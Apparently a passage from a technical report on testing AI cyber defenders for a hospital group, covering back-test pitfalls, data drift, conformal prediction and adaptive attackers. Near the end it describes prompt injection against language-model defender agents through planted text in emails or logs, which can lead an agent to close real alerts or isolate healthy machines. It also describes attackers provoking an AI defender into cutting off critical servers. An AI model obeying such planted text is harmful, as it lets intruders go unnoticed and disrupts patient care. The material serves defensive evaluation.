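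A decade later, Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from the leading security conferences for ten common machine learning pitfalls. At least two reviewers read each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. They found unrepresentative data at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping (training on information that would not be available in practice) in 73%. More than half of the papers tested only in the laboratory or used unsuitable performance measures. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and the text discussed the problem in only 22% of instances. The team chose prominent papers rather than a random sample, which if anything makes the result more worrying. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends the list to anyone designing an experiment.

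To see how much a pitfall can inflate a result, Arp and colleagues repeated an experiment with Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to a set of neural networks. The test data was a two-hour recording of a network of three PCs and nine smart devices, during which the Mirai botnet software infected the network. They compared Kitsune with a rule that only counts packets and raises an alarm if a ten-second window contains unusually many or few. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack was so conspicuous that counting packets was enough to detect it, and the normal traffic seemed to stop when it began. A real intruder would be much harder to detect. A high score on this recording is therefore no evidence that a complex detector is better than a simple one, though the experiment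 shows little about how well Kitsune works elsewhere.

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, looked for such weaknesses in seven widely cited datasets with more than 65 kinds of attack, and found questionable design choices in all seven. In one dataset, the network protocol and a counter that limits how far a packet can travel were enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, though neither has any evident connection with how the attacks work. In CICIDS2017, every attack meant to overload a web server requested the same default page, so 97% of the replies were within 1% of the same size, which no harmless flow had. A published neural network with 100 inputs per connection scored 99.7% on these attacks, and so did a much simpler model with three inputs.

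The same team reviewed 38 papers that use the datasets and found that few researchers had looked at the underlying traffic. They stress that a flawed dataset does not invalidate every result based on it. Researchers may still be able to use the dataset to compare two methods, provided the flaw does not favour one of them.

The hospital group's own records can contain shortcuts too. Suppose most of the labelled attacks in its archive come from exercises in which a hired team attacked the hospitals from the same few laptops, always on weekdays. An AI defender could score 99% by recognising the laptops. The group can check for this by removing addresses and times from the data and rerunning the back-test. It can also test a trivial rule on the same records, such as flagging every alert about a command-line tool contacting a new address. If the rule catches 97% of the attacks with as few false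 positives, the AI defender's 99% is much less impressive.

### Tests the system has already seen

Data snooping can be hard to spot even when developers keep training and test records apart. They may pick the threshold that gives the best result on the test records, which makes the reported error rates too low. Shuffling the records before splitting them has a similar effect, because the system then trains on some alerts that came after the ones it is tested on. A fair back-test therefore keeps the records in chronological order.

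Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers often test an agent in the same environment in which they trained it. In other branches of machine learning, this would be testing on the training data. An agent that has defended one simulated network a million times may have learned little more than where that network's servers are.

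If an agent is built on a large language model, the hospital group may be unable to tell which attacks were covered in its training data. That data includes incident reports, malware analyses and security blogs. If a back-test replays an intrusion that Microsoft has described in public, such as the one at QNET, the model may recognise a file name or an address from the published account. It could then ask to isolate the right device before the alerts justified it. The score would partly measure recall of published accounts, which is of no use against an intrusion that nobody has written about yet.

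The safest remedy is to use incidents that the group never published, preferably from after the model's training cutoff. If there are too few, staff can change the names, addresses and file identifiers in public incidents and see whether the score falls. A clear fall suggests that the model had memorised the incidents. An unchanged score is less informative, because a famous attack may be recognisable from its sequence of steps alone.

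### What would have happened next

Suppose now that the hospital group has accurate labels, no shortcuts and records that the AI defender has never seen. The records still come from a time when analysts made the decisions. Every isolation changes what happens afterwards, and the log contains only what followed from the analysts' decisions.

The November 2021 attack at the Illinois centre shows how soon a recorded attack diverges from the one an AI defender would have faced. The intruder got into the database server at 03:42. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11, by which time the attack had set off about 1,100 alerts. An AI defender that isolated the server at the first alert would have prevented nearly all the others. A back-test that replays the log would still present them, and might credit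 the AI defender with 1,100 correct decisions when it had made only one. The back-test also could not show whether the intruder would have given up or returned through another machine.

*Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) gives a practical example of the gap in the records. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool. They ran the tool repeatedly against a laboratory network of eight machines protected by Microsoft's EDR. Alerts from earlier runs accumulated until the EDR rated the machines as high-risk. It then began to isolate them, contain user accounts and stop the tool's actions before they could leave any records. Several runs in a row produced almost no records. Anyone relying on those records would have thought the attack tool harmless, and would have had almost nothing for another defender to detect in a test. Prinos and Brush now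 clear old alerts and isolations after each experiment.

The back-test can count mistaken isolations but cannot estimate H, the harm that each one does. If analysts correctly left a laboratory machine alone, it kept working, so the log contains no record of the blood tests that isolating it might have delayed.

### Estimating a new policy from old decisions

Statisticians have a method for part of this problem, called off-policy evaluation. It estimates how well a new policy would do from records made under an old one. Here a policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Write μ(a|x) for the probability that the analysts take action a in situation x, and π(a|x) for the probability that the AI defender does. Let rᵢ be the outcome of recorded case i, such as the hours of work lost. With n recorded cases, the *importance-sampling* estimate of the AI defender's average outcome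 is

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × rᵢ

where the sum runs over all n cases. The ratio in square brackets is the weight of a case. A case counts for more if the AI defender would take the recorded action more often than the analysts did, and for nothing if the AI defender would never take it. This corrects for the difference between the two policies. The analysts take an action with probability μ, and each time it carries the weight π/μ, so on average it contributes μ × π/μ = π, exactly as often as the AI defender would take it.

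An AI defender might always isolate a laboratory machine after a certain type of alert, whereas analysts did so in only one of every 200 cases. Out of 2,000 recorded cases, the 1,990 in which analysts left the machine alone have a weight of zero, so the estimate depends entirely on the other 10, which have a weight of 200 each. If one of those 10 isolations delayed blood results, the estimate is 200 / 2,000, or one delay per ten isolations. If none did, the estimate is zero. But even if the true rate is one in ten, there is a 35% chance that ten isolations will cause no delays.

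If analysts never isolated a machine in that situation, μ is zero and there is no estimate, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. This is likely for the login server. Sensible analysts do not cut off every login in the hospitals because of a routine alert, so their records contain no examples of the action that could do the most harm. The same problem occurs if staff follow a strict playbook, because each situation then has only one recorded action.

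The formula also assumes that x includes everything that influenced the analysts' decision. An analyst may phone the laboratory first and isolate the machine during a quiet half-hour. If the log records the alert and the isolation but not the call, the ten isolations will look safer than the AI defender's would be, because the AI defender does not phone anyone. Outcomes can also be missing from the log. If a nurse's complaint gets no further than the IT service desk, the recorded harm is zero.

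The group could fit a model that predicts the outcome of each action, including those the analysts did not try, instead of weighting old cases. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches by using the weighted cases, where the actual outcome is known, to correct the model's predictions. The result is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities of the analysts choosing each action are right. Where analysts never took an action, there are no cases to correct the predictions with, so the estimate depends entirely on the model's predictions. A simulated network can supply some of the missing outcomes if it resembles the hospitals' networks closely enough.

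### When one decision leads to the next

So far each alert has required one decision. An agent built on a language model makes many, such as which logins to fetch, before it takes any containment action. Suppose an investigation takes twelve decisions and the agent gets each right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.98¹², or about 78%, so more than one investigation in five would include a mistake. For 95% of investigations to be free of mistakes, the agent would have to get each decision right 99.6% of the time.

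An agent that fetches the wrong day's logins may notice and try again, but other mistakes lead to more. If the agent looks up the wrong laptop at the third step, everything it reads afterwards concerns the wrong device, and it may isolate a healthy machine for apparently good reasons. Suppose an agent makes twelve decisions and is right 98% of the time as long as it has made no mistake. If errors are independent, it makes 0.24 wrong decisions on average. If the first error makes every later decision wrong too, the average is 1.45, six times as many.

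A back-test can easily hide this. Suppose the agent has to choose the next step at each point in a past investigation, and after a wrong choice the test continues from what the human analyst did. The resulting 98% measures how well the agent does when it always has an expert's work to continue from. The group should let the agent run whole investigations on its own and score how they end. This is possible for steps that only read stored data, such as looking up a login, if the group has kept all the data the agent might request. It is no longer possible once the agent takes an action that changes the network.

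Off-policy evaluation does not solve this problem, because it multiplies the weights of successive decisions. If the analysts would have chosen the agent's action half the time at each of twelve steps, only about one recorded investigation in 4,096 (2¹²) would match the agent's choices throughout, and it would have a weight of 4,096. Even a busy SOC would need years of records to obtain a handful of matches.

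### What a back-test can establish

Back-tests are most useful for ruling systems out. An AI defender that misses a third of the attacks in the archive is unlikely to do better against attacks that nobody has catalogued. One bad case can be enough to rule a system out. If the system would have isolated the login server because of a routine update, the group knows that it can make this mistake, whatever its average score. Failing is more informative than passing because most faults in test data, such as shortcuts and unnoticed attacks, make a system look better than it is. Wrong labels can make a system look worse than it is, as they did with the botnet flows in CICIDS2017, so the group should check the labels of failed cases before rejecting a system.

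Comparisons between two versions of the AI defender are also fairly reliable. If both versions judge the same alerts and neither has seen them before, faults in the labels affect both. Staff can then examine the alerts on which the versions disagree, which is far less work than checking all 20,000 a day. The group can rerun the comparison after each update to find attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses.

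The back-test also gives a usable estimate of the workload. The figure of 22 isolations a day depends only on how many alerts the system flags, so wrong labels don't affect it. It may change once the AI defender is live, because isolating a device early prevents some later alerts, while new kinds of attack or software produce others.

The group should therefore report what the test measured: on alerts from stated months, none of which the developers had used, the system flagged 99% of those that analysts had traced to attacks and 0.1% of the rest. This result does not measure how many attacks the system would stop or how much care it would disrupt. However, it is enough to rule out letting the AI defender cut off every device it flags, because that would cause 20 mistaken isolations a day and the group cannot estimate from the records how much disruption isolating a login server would cause.

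## Testing whether performance holds when the network and the attacks change

The back-test's error rates apply to the hospital group's network as it was in the months the records cover. Since then, the group may have replaced its laptops or taken over another hospital, and the criminals who attack hospitals may have switched tools. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a system and the data it meets in use. Such shifts can make the AI defender's error rates much worse even without deliberate evasion, which is a separate problem.

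### What can change

Let x be everything the AI defender observes about an alert, and y be whether the alert is actually an attack or harmless. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) classifies shifts according to which probability changes.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), how often different inputs occur. Suppose the IT department installs new software on every workstation, and the installer triggers thousands of alerts of a previously rare kind that the AI defender often misjudges. If its false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1% for one day, it isolates about 200 healthy devices that day instead of 20. The average rate for the year rises only from 0.1% to 0.102%, so an annual figure would hide the wards' worst day.

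*Prior probability shift* is a change in P(y), the share of alerts that belong to attacks. If a phishing campaign raises the number of attack alerts from 2 to 20 a day and the error rates hold, precision rises from 9% to about 50%. In a quiet month with one attack alert every five days, it falls to 1%. At that precision, acting at once is better than waiting for an analyst only if the loss from waiting is at least about a hundred times the harm of a mistaken isolation, even though the AI defender behaves as before.

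*Concept drift*, in the strict sense, is a change in P(y|x), which means that the correct label for the same input changes. For example, a contractor might repair hospital computers for years through a remote-support program. If the contract ends in June, and from July only intruders use the program, the alerts it triggers will look the same as before. An AI defender that has learned to ignore those alerts will miss the attacks.

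Barbero and colleagues concede that it can be extremely difficult to work out how much of a system's error comes from each type. Security researchers therefore tend to call every type concept drift.

### How random splits hide the decline

The most detailed evidence comes from Android malware, because researchers have millions of apps with dates attached. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, to test published malware classifiers. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R, another name for the true-positive rate:

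F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. It also depends on how common attacks are. The hospital group's back-test would score 0.17 because its precision is 9%, so the F1 scores in malware studies do not transfer to the hospitals. How fast those scores fall is more informative than the scores themselves.

Researchers usually split their data into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until every part has been used for testing. The classifiers Drebin and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 on this test. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

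Much of the drop occurs because malware comes in families of close variants. A random split puts some members of nearly every family into the training data, including families that appeared only after the classifier would have gone into use. Test results can also mislead if the malicious apps in a collection are older than the harmless ones. The classifier can then tell them apart by whether they call newer Android functions, without learning what makes an app malicious.

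Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a fair test. All training examples must be older than all test examples, the harmless and malicious test examples must come from the same period, and the share of malware must be realistic. The share of malware matters as much as the dates. With 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when the dates were in order.

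They also proposed a measure called *area under time* (AUT), the average height of the performance curve:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)] / 2

Here f(xₖ) is the performance, such as F1, in test period k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A system with perfect performance in every period would score 1. Over 24 months, Drebin scored 0.58, MaMaDroid 0.32, and a neural network using the same inputs as Drebin 0.64. On random splits, the neural network and Drebin had performed about equally well.

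That ranking did not hold in an extended version of the study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), which used 259,230 apps and tested over four years. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 and the neural network's 0.49. These averages also hide large changes over time. Drebin's score, measured in three-month windows, stayed at about 0.74 for nine months, then fell to 0.31 early in the third year, recovered to 0.55 and ended at 0.14. Barbero and colleagues, who saw a similar drop at the end of the same period, attributed it to a shortage of apps from the last months.

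Android may be an unusually harsh case. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs, where a classifier trained on three months of data had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. For PDF files the AUT was 0.97, though over only ten weeks. They attribute the difference partly to Windows developing more slowly. Most hospital workstations run Windows, but an AI defender judges network behaviour as well as files, and any new hospital software can change that behaviour.

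Newer data shows what happens to a classifier that nobody updates for a decade. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained several standard models on the first two years. These are the results for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees:

| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
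| 2013–14, months held back from training | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The model missed far more malware while raising fewer false alarms. An AI defender that declined in this way would isolate fewer healthy devices each year, so nurses would complain less and the SOC might conclude that the system was improving.

Detectors based on language models may age more slowly. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes one that looks up known programs whose code does similar things to the code it is examining. Over a test period of about a year and a half, its F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while an older type of classifier fell from 0.948 to 0.905. The proposed explanation is that new malware often keeps the logic of old malware even when its code looks different. This is promising, but splitting the data by date controls only the dates of the stored examples,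 and the language model's training data may have included information about malware from the test period.

### A test for the hospital group

To test for decline over time, the group puts its alerts in chronological order and freezes the AI defender, including its thresholds and prompts, as it would have been on some past date. It then runs the frozen system on each later month's alerts and plots the results. The records have to cover a long enough period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* points out that a single snapshot cannot show drift, however it is split. CICIDS2017 covers only five days of traffic, so it is unsuitable for this test.

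Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 cases per time slot as a rule of thumb. The group has about 600,000 alerts a month, so it can plot false positives daily, and the software rollout would show up as a spike. Only about 60 alerts a month come from attacks, and a single attack may account for most of them, so a monthly detection rate would be largely noise. It makes more sense to plot detection by quarter and list every attack the system missed.

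In the next test, the group trains the system on all but one of its hospitals, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each hospital. The worst result is a better guide than the average to how the system might perform in a hospital that the group has just taken over.

Studies that train a detector on one network and test it on another suggest that it may perform poorly on the new one. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on each of two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON IoT, and tested them on the other. The random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, performed best when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but its performance dropped sharply in both directions when they came from different ones. A simpler model trained on UNSW-NB15 found only 5.41% of the attacks in TON IoT,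 although most of its alarms were correct. Part of the loss occurred because the datasets share only seven features, so the models had less information than in the tests on their home data. The hospitals can avoid this loss of information if they all use the same EDR.

*The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) changed only the attacks. Each detector was tested on harmless traffic from its home network mixed with attacks from other networks, and it missed most of these attacks. However, one detector recognised botnet traffic well, with an F1 of 0.82, although its training data contained no botnet attacks. Since the harmless traffic stayed the same, the false-positive rate could not change. This design therefore cannot show the hospital group whether a new site would have many mistaken isolations, whereas holding out a whole hospital changes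 the harmless activity as well.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can be sensitive to much smaller changes. In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a report on a workshop of 25 specialists, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn that such agents' policies are brittle when their environment changes modestly. One cause is that many agents take a fixed-length list of numbers as input, with some entries for each machine, so adding a ward's workstations would require a longer list. Neural networks that process each machine's features separately, together with the connections between machines, cope better with new layouts. Hicks and colleagues also advise developers to state what they don't know about the target network before training begins, so that they can vary those things in training and testing.

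Finally, the group holds out whole families of attack. For example, it removes from the training data every alert caused by one ransomware gang's tools, then tests whether the AI defender still recognises the gang. This approximates the arrival of a new gang but does not replace the chronological test, because known attackers change too. In *AndroTruth* (2025), two systems that assign malware to families did much worse on later samples than on random splits, even though every family in the test had appeared in the training data.

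### Noticing that something is unfamiliar

These tests show how the AI defender would have coped with past changes. It also needs a way to notice new ones while it runs, and the simplest is to compare today's alerts with those from the test period. One common statistic is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(x) × ln [q(x) / p(x)]

Here p(x) is the share of alerts of type x in the reference period, q(x) is the share today, and the sum runs over all types. If the command-line tool normally appears in 2% of alerts, D is about 0.0006 on a day when it appears in 2.5%. On the day of the rollout it appears in 20%, and D is about 0.30, five hundred times as large.

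D changes when a large share of the traffic changes, whether or not the change matters. Only two alerts a day, one in ten thousand, come from attacks, so D would hardly change if attackers replaced all their tools. The remote-support program would not change D either if people used it as often as before.

Other methods score each case separately. CADE, a detector of drifting samples, trains a neural network to place similar programs close together, then measures how far a new program lies from the centre of the nearest class. The classifier's errors should fall on the distant programs, but Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found nearly the reverse on recent Android apps. Among the 1% of predictions that CADE's distance score rated most trustworthy, 17% were wrong, compared with about 8% overall.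 New malware that resembles a known harmless app lies close to the centre of the harmless class, and the classifier mislabels it with high confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is more ambitious, because it offers a mathematical limit on how often a system is wrong. It starts with a *nonconformity score*, any number that measures how unusual a case looks compared with past cases of a given class. The group sets aside n past harmless alerts for calibration and scores them. When a new alert arrives, the system scores it the same way and computes

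p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If the group keeps 9,999 harmless alerts and only four look as unusual as the new one, p is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The system repeats the calculation with past attack alerts, then keeps every label whose p-value is above the limit ε that the group has chosen for that label.

The guarantee follows from how the new alert's score ranks against the old ones. If the new alert is harmless and the old and new harmless alerts are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that its p-value is at or below ε is therefore at most ε, so the system keeps the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds for any model, though with a poor model the system will often keep both labels.

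The hospital group could set ε at 0.1% for "harmless" and 1% for "attack", and let the AI defender isolate a device only when "attack" is the only label left. On average, it would then make at most 20 mistaken isolations a day and wrongly rule out an attack for at most 1% of attack alerts. These figures match the error rates in the back-test, but here they are guaranteed limits. If both labels remain, the alert is ambiguous, and if neither remains, the alert is unlike anything in the records. In either case, the AI defender does not act and passes the alert to an analyst.

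Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across alerts. The AI defender could isolate the login server every time that server raised a harmless alert and still stay within the limit, as long as such alerts were rare.

### Why the guarantee fails when it is needed

The rollout breaks the assumption of exchangeability because its alerts all arrive on one day, after the calibration alerts, and come from new software. Without that assumption, there is no guaranteed limit on the number of mistaken isolations that day. Only 0.1% of past harmless alerts scored above the limit, but 1% of that day's alerts do, so there are 200 mistaken isolations instead of the promised maximum of 20.

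Attack alerts are not exchangeable even in a stable network, because they come in bursts. Someone calibrating on the Illinois centre's 1,114 attack alerts would have only three independent examples. The method fails completely on the remote-support program, because its alerts look just like the harmless ones in the records. "Harmless" is then the only label left, so the system doesn't decline to classify them.

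Barbero and colleagues observed the failure in practice when they applied an existing rejection method based on conformal prediction to Android apps from the years after training. The predictions it kept were about as accurate as those it rejected. Their own system, Transcendent, does not offer the guarantee and treats a low p-value as a warning that an app is unlike the training data. A classifier trained on apps from 2014 had an AUT between 0.44 and 0.48 over the following four years. For the predictions that Transcendent kept, the AUT was between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version, and nearly all of the rejected predictions were wrong.

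Later results are more mixed. Herzog and colleagues compared 16 ways of scoring confidence, including four versions of Transcendent, on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Although the classifiers received 400 new labelled apps every month, they all lost between 0.008 and 0.016 of F1 a month. No method placed more than a third of a month's errors among its 400 least confident predictions. The Transcendent versions raised F1 by 0.06 to 0.07 on the predictions they kept, but their ability to rank errors deteriorated faster than that of the classifiers they were built on. Herzog and colleagues set the cut-offs without labels, unlike Barbero and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. On some older datasets, there was no decline.

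One repair statisticians have proposed is to weight each calibration case by the ratio of its frequency now to its frequency when the calibration data were collected. This restores the guarantee if only P(x) has changed and the group knows the ratios. It cannot help with software absent from the calibration data, because there are no cases to reweight.

Another repair adjusts the limit after every case:

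εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the system ruled out the correct label for case t and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. After an error the limit falls, so the system keeps more labels and declines more often. The long-run error rate then approaches ε even if the data keeps shifting. But the update needs the correct label, which may take weeks to arrive, and by then the rollout would be long over. The long-run average can also be correct even if the system makes 200 mistaken isolations in one day.

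Recalibrating on recent unlabelled data can at least control how often the system declines, though not very well. Herzog and colleagues reset each cut-off monthly, aiming to send about 12% of apps to analysts, but the actual averages ranged from 9% to 24%.

### What it costs to decline

Barbero and colleagues allowed Transcendent to reject up to 15% of apps during calibration. At the hospital group, the same share would be 3,000 alerts a day, or two a minute. Their paper cites an estimate that an average company can examine about 80 samples a day, which is 0.4% of the hospitals' alerts. The group could apply the check only when the AI defender proposes to isolate a device. This normally happens about 22 times a day, but it would happen about 200 times on the day of the rollout. If each alert took 15 minutes to review, a single analyst would need 50 hours to get through them all, and any of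 them could be a real attack.

An attack is missed if its alert waits too long, and new attacks are especially likely to look unfamiliar. For nine of the 16 methods that Herzog and colleagues tested, declining to make some predictions lowered F1 on the rest, because it held back correct detections faster than it removed errors. In the worst case, F1 fell by 0.36.

The AI defender should therefore base its response to an unfamiliar alert on which machine is affected. It can still isolate a billing clerk's laptop at night, but it should leave the login server to an analyst. Barbero and colleagues suggest graded responses. A website that suspects an account is fake could demand proof of identity when the account resembles its classifier's training data, and only a simple puzzle when it does not. In the hospital, the defender might block a laptop's new outside connections for ten minutes while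 an analyst investigates.

### Retraining changes the system that passed the tests

Declining gains time but teaches the AI defender nothing about the new software or the new gang. The usual remedy, according to *Trident* (2026), is to have experts label new samples periodically and retrain the classifier on them. Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's AUT over four years was 0.50 without updates. Monthly retraining on every new app raised it to 0.79 but required 201,490 labels, about 138 a day. Labelling only the 1% of apps the classifier was least certain about required 1,993 labels and raised the AUT to 0.63, nearly half the full gain.

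Letting a system label its own training data saves experts' time but can reinforce its errors. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that works this way. Its performance held steady for most of two years, then deteriorated in the last four months because it was learning from its own mistakes. An AI defender would be just as vulnerable, because its mistaken isolations can look like successes, and retraining on them would teach it to isolate healthy laptops more often.

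Even with good labels, retraining creates a problem for assurance, because the back-test's 99% and 0.1% were measured on the old model. The new model may recognise last month's ransomware but have forgotten an attack from two years ago, a known weakness of models that learn in stages. The group can keep the old model, which it has tested but which is slowly getting worse, or switch to one that nobody has tested. If the AI defender relies on a supplier's language model, the supplier may change the model without the group choosing to.

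The newest records are also needed for both training and testing. One option is to test the retraining procedure as well as each model. The group simulates retraining every quarter over the past two years and tests each version on the quarter that followed. This shows how well a freshly retrained version usually performs and how much the versions differ. Each new version then has to pass the chronological, site and family tests, and staff compare its decisions with the old version's before approving it for live use.

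If the group holds back one month of alerts for testing and waits about two more for investigations to finish, a new version goes live about three months after its last training example. The decay curve shows whether that delay is acceptable. Drebin's performance barely fell in its first nine months, so a three-month delay would have done little harm, but a system that declined within weeks would be out of date before testing finished.

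## Testing against an attacker who studies the defender

New software and new criminal gangs can worsen the AI defender's error rates without anyone targeting it, but an *adaptive attacker* deliberately learns how the defender behaves and changes tactics accordingly. The hospital group's back-test is a poor guide to performance against such an attacker, because the 99% is an average over past attacks and this attacker will choose whichever attack works best.

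Suppose a system stops attacks of type i with probability rᵢ, and type i made up a share wᵢ of past attacks. A back-test estimates the weighted average, Σ wᵢ × rᵢ. An attacker who knows the system's weak spots uses the type with the lowest rᵢ, however rare it was in the past. A system that always stops the types behind 99% of past attacks but never stops the type behind the other 1% scores 99% on the back-test, yet an informed attacker gets through every time.

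An attacker has to make repeated attempts to find the weak spot. If every variation of an attack had an independent 1% chance of going unnoticed, the attacker would need 69 variations for an even chance of getting at least one through. Inside the hospitals, most of those attempts would end with the attacker losing a foothold and the SOC receiving an alert. But the attacker may be able to buy the same security product and practise on a few machines of their own until an attack goes unnoticed.

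AI makes such attempts cheaper. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports on a November post by the NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for red teams, the specialists who test an organisation by attacking it at its request. Cheap open models and illegally resold access keep costs down. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission. According to the NCSC, the agents exploit no new weaknesses. Attackers gain speed, scale and persistence, which they also need to search for a defender's weak spots.

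The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* a week later. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. An evaluator can no longer assume that attackers will make only a few attempts by hand, although the test involved breaking into a practice network rather than studying an AI defender.

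### Three routes for an attacker

The most obvious route is to avoid notice. An intruder who knows roughly what the AI defender reacts to can keep to tools that technicians use every day, or spread the work over weeks. The intruder can also draw the defender's attention elsewhere.

In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) tested whether an attacker could learn to mislead a defender in this way. Meijer used reinforcement learning to train a defender in CybORG, a simulated network, where it did well against the simulator's scripted attackers. She then froze the defender and trained a new attacker against it. This attacker could not see inside the defender or alter its data, and could influence it only by acting in the network. The defender's ability to protect the most important server fell by more than 40%. The result comes from one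 defender in one small simulation, and the attacker had as many practice runs as its training needed, which a real intruder could get only by practising on a copy.

Attackers can also provoke an AI defender into harming its own network. This could happen to the hospital group even if its detector were perfect, flagging every attack alert and no harmless ones. An intruder with one stolen password could start a conspicuous attack on the login server, with no hope of taking it over. The alert would be genuine, so the AI defender would isolate the server within seconds, and nobody in any of the hospitals could open a patient record. The intruder would have caused much of the disruption of a ransomware attack without running any ransomware. A back-test would still give the system a perfect score, because it would count the isolation as a correct detection.

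The earlier rule for acting at once, p × L > (1 − p) × H, does not prevent this. When the alert is certainly genuine, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so the rule always favours isolation. It assumes that an analyst would have isolated the device too, only later. An analyst who recognised the provocation would disable the stolen account and leave the server running. For critical assets the group needs the stricter condition

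p × L > H,

which counts the harm of isolation whether or not the attack is real. The login server may well fail it, because H there can be as large as L.

An intruder can also provoke the defender into isolating many machines at once. If the intruder makes 200 machines an hour look infected, and staff take half an hour to reconnect each one, about 100 machines are offline at any moment, compared with 0.4 on an ordinary day. In *AI vs. AI*, a poster on British defence research, Miles warns that AI defenders add a new attack surface to the systems they protect. The defender's permission to isolate devices is part of that surface.

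If the agent is built on a language model, an attacker can also try to manipulate it through the text it reads. Emails, file names and log entries that the attacker wrote reach the model in the same stream of text as the hospital group's instructions, and the model may treat a planted sentence as a command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It might lead the agent to close a genuine alert, so that the intruder goes unnoticed, or to isolate a healthy machine. The attacker may not need access to the network, since anyone can email the billing office. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that testers got past defences against prompt injection when they adapted their attacks to those defences. The group should therefore assume that some planted instructions will succeed, and test what the agent could do after following one.

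### How much a defender loses to a trained opponent

Game theory can describe a contest in which one side chooses a defence and the other chooses an attack. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2023) treats cyber defence as a game between a "blue" defender and a "red" attacker. It lists three open problems for reinforcement learning in this field: making defenders hard to exploit, handling the vast number of states a network can be in, and handling the vast number of possible actions.

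*Exploitability* is the defender's result against its usual opponents minus its result against an opponent trained to beat it:

E = V(usual opponents) − V(trained opponent)

Suppose the hospital group can tolerate only a limited number of mistaken isolations, so it can make its AI defender highly sensitive to suspicious programs or to suspicious logins, but not both. An attacker can use ransomware or stolen logins, and 90% of past attacks used ransomware. The percentages below are invented. They are shares of whole attacks that the defender stops before they do serious harm, so they are not comparable with the 99% in the back-test, which is a share of alerts.

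| Defence | Against ransomware | Against stolen logins | Average over past attacks | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to programs | 90% | 40% | 85% | 40% | 45 points |
| Sensitive to logins | 50% | 80% | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Random mix of the two | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

Sensitivity to programs would score much better in a back-test, at 85% against 53%. But an attacker who knew the defender had chosen this would switch to stolen logins, and the defender would then stop only 40% of attacks.

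The third row is a *mixed strategy*, which picks between the defences at random. Let q be the probability that the defender is sensitive to programs on a given day. The defender stops 50 + 40q per cent of ransomware attacks and 80 − 40q per cent of attacks with stolen logins. When q is 0.375, it stops 65 per cent of either kind. The attacker then gains nothing by switching, and the worst case is 15 points better than that of the safer fixed defence. If attackers never adapt, however, this protection lowers the share of attacks the group stops by 20 points.

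The mix works only while the attacker cannot tell which defence is in force, so the random choice must be kept as secret as a password. An intruder who found out each day's choice would use stolen logins against the first defence and ransomware against the second. The defender would then stop about 46% of attacks (0.375 × 40 + 0.625 × 50), which is worse than always being sensitive to logins.

Low exploitability alone does not make a good defender. A switched-off system stops no attacks from anyone, so its exploitability is zero. The group should report the worst-case result alongside the exploitability.

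### The double-oracle procedure

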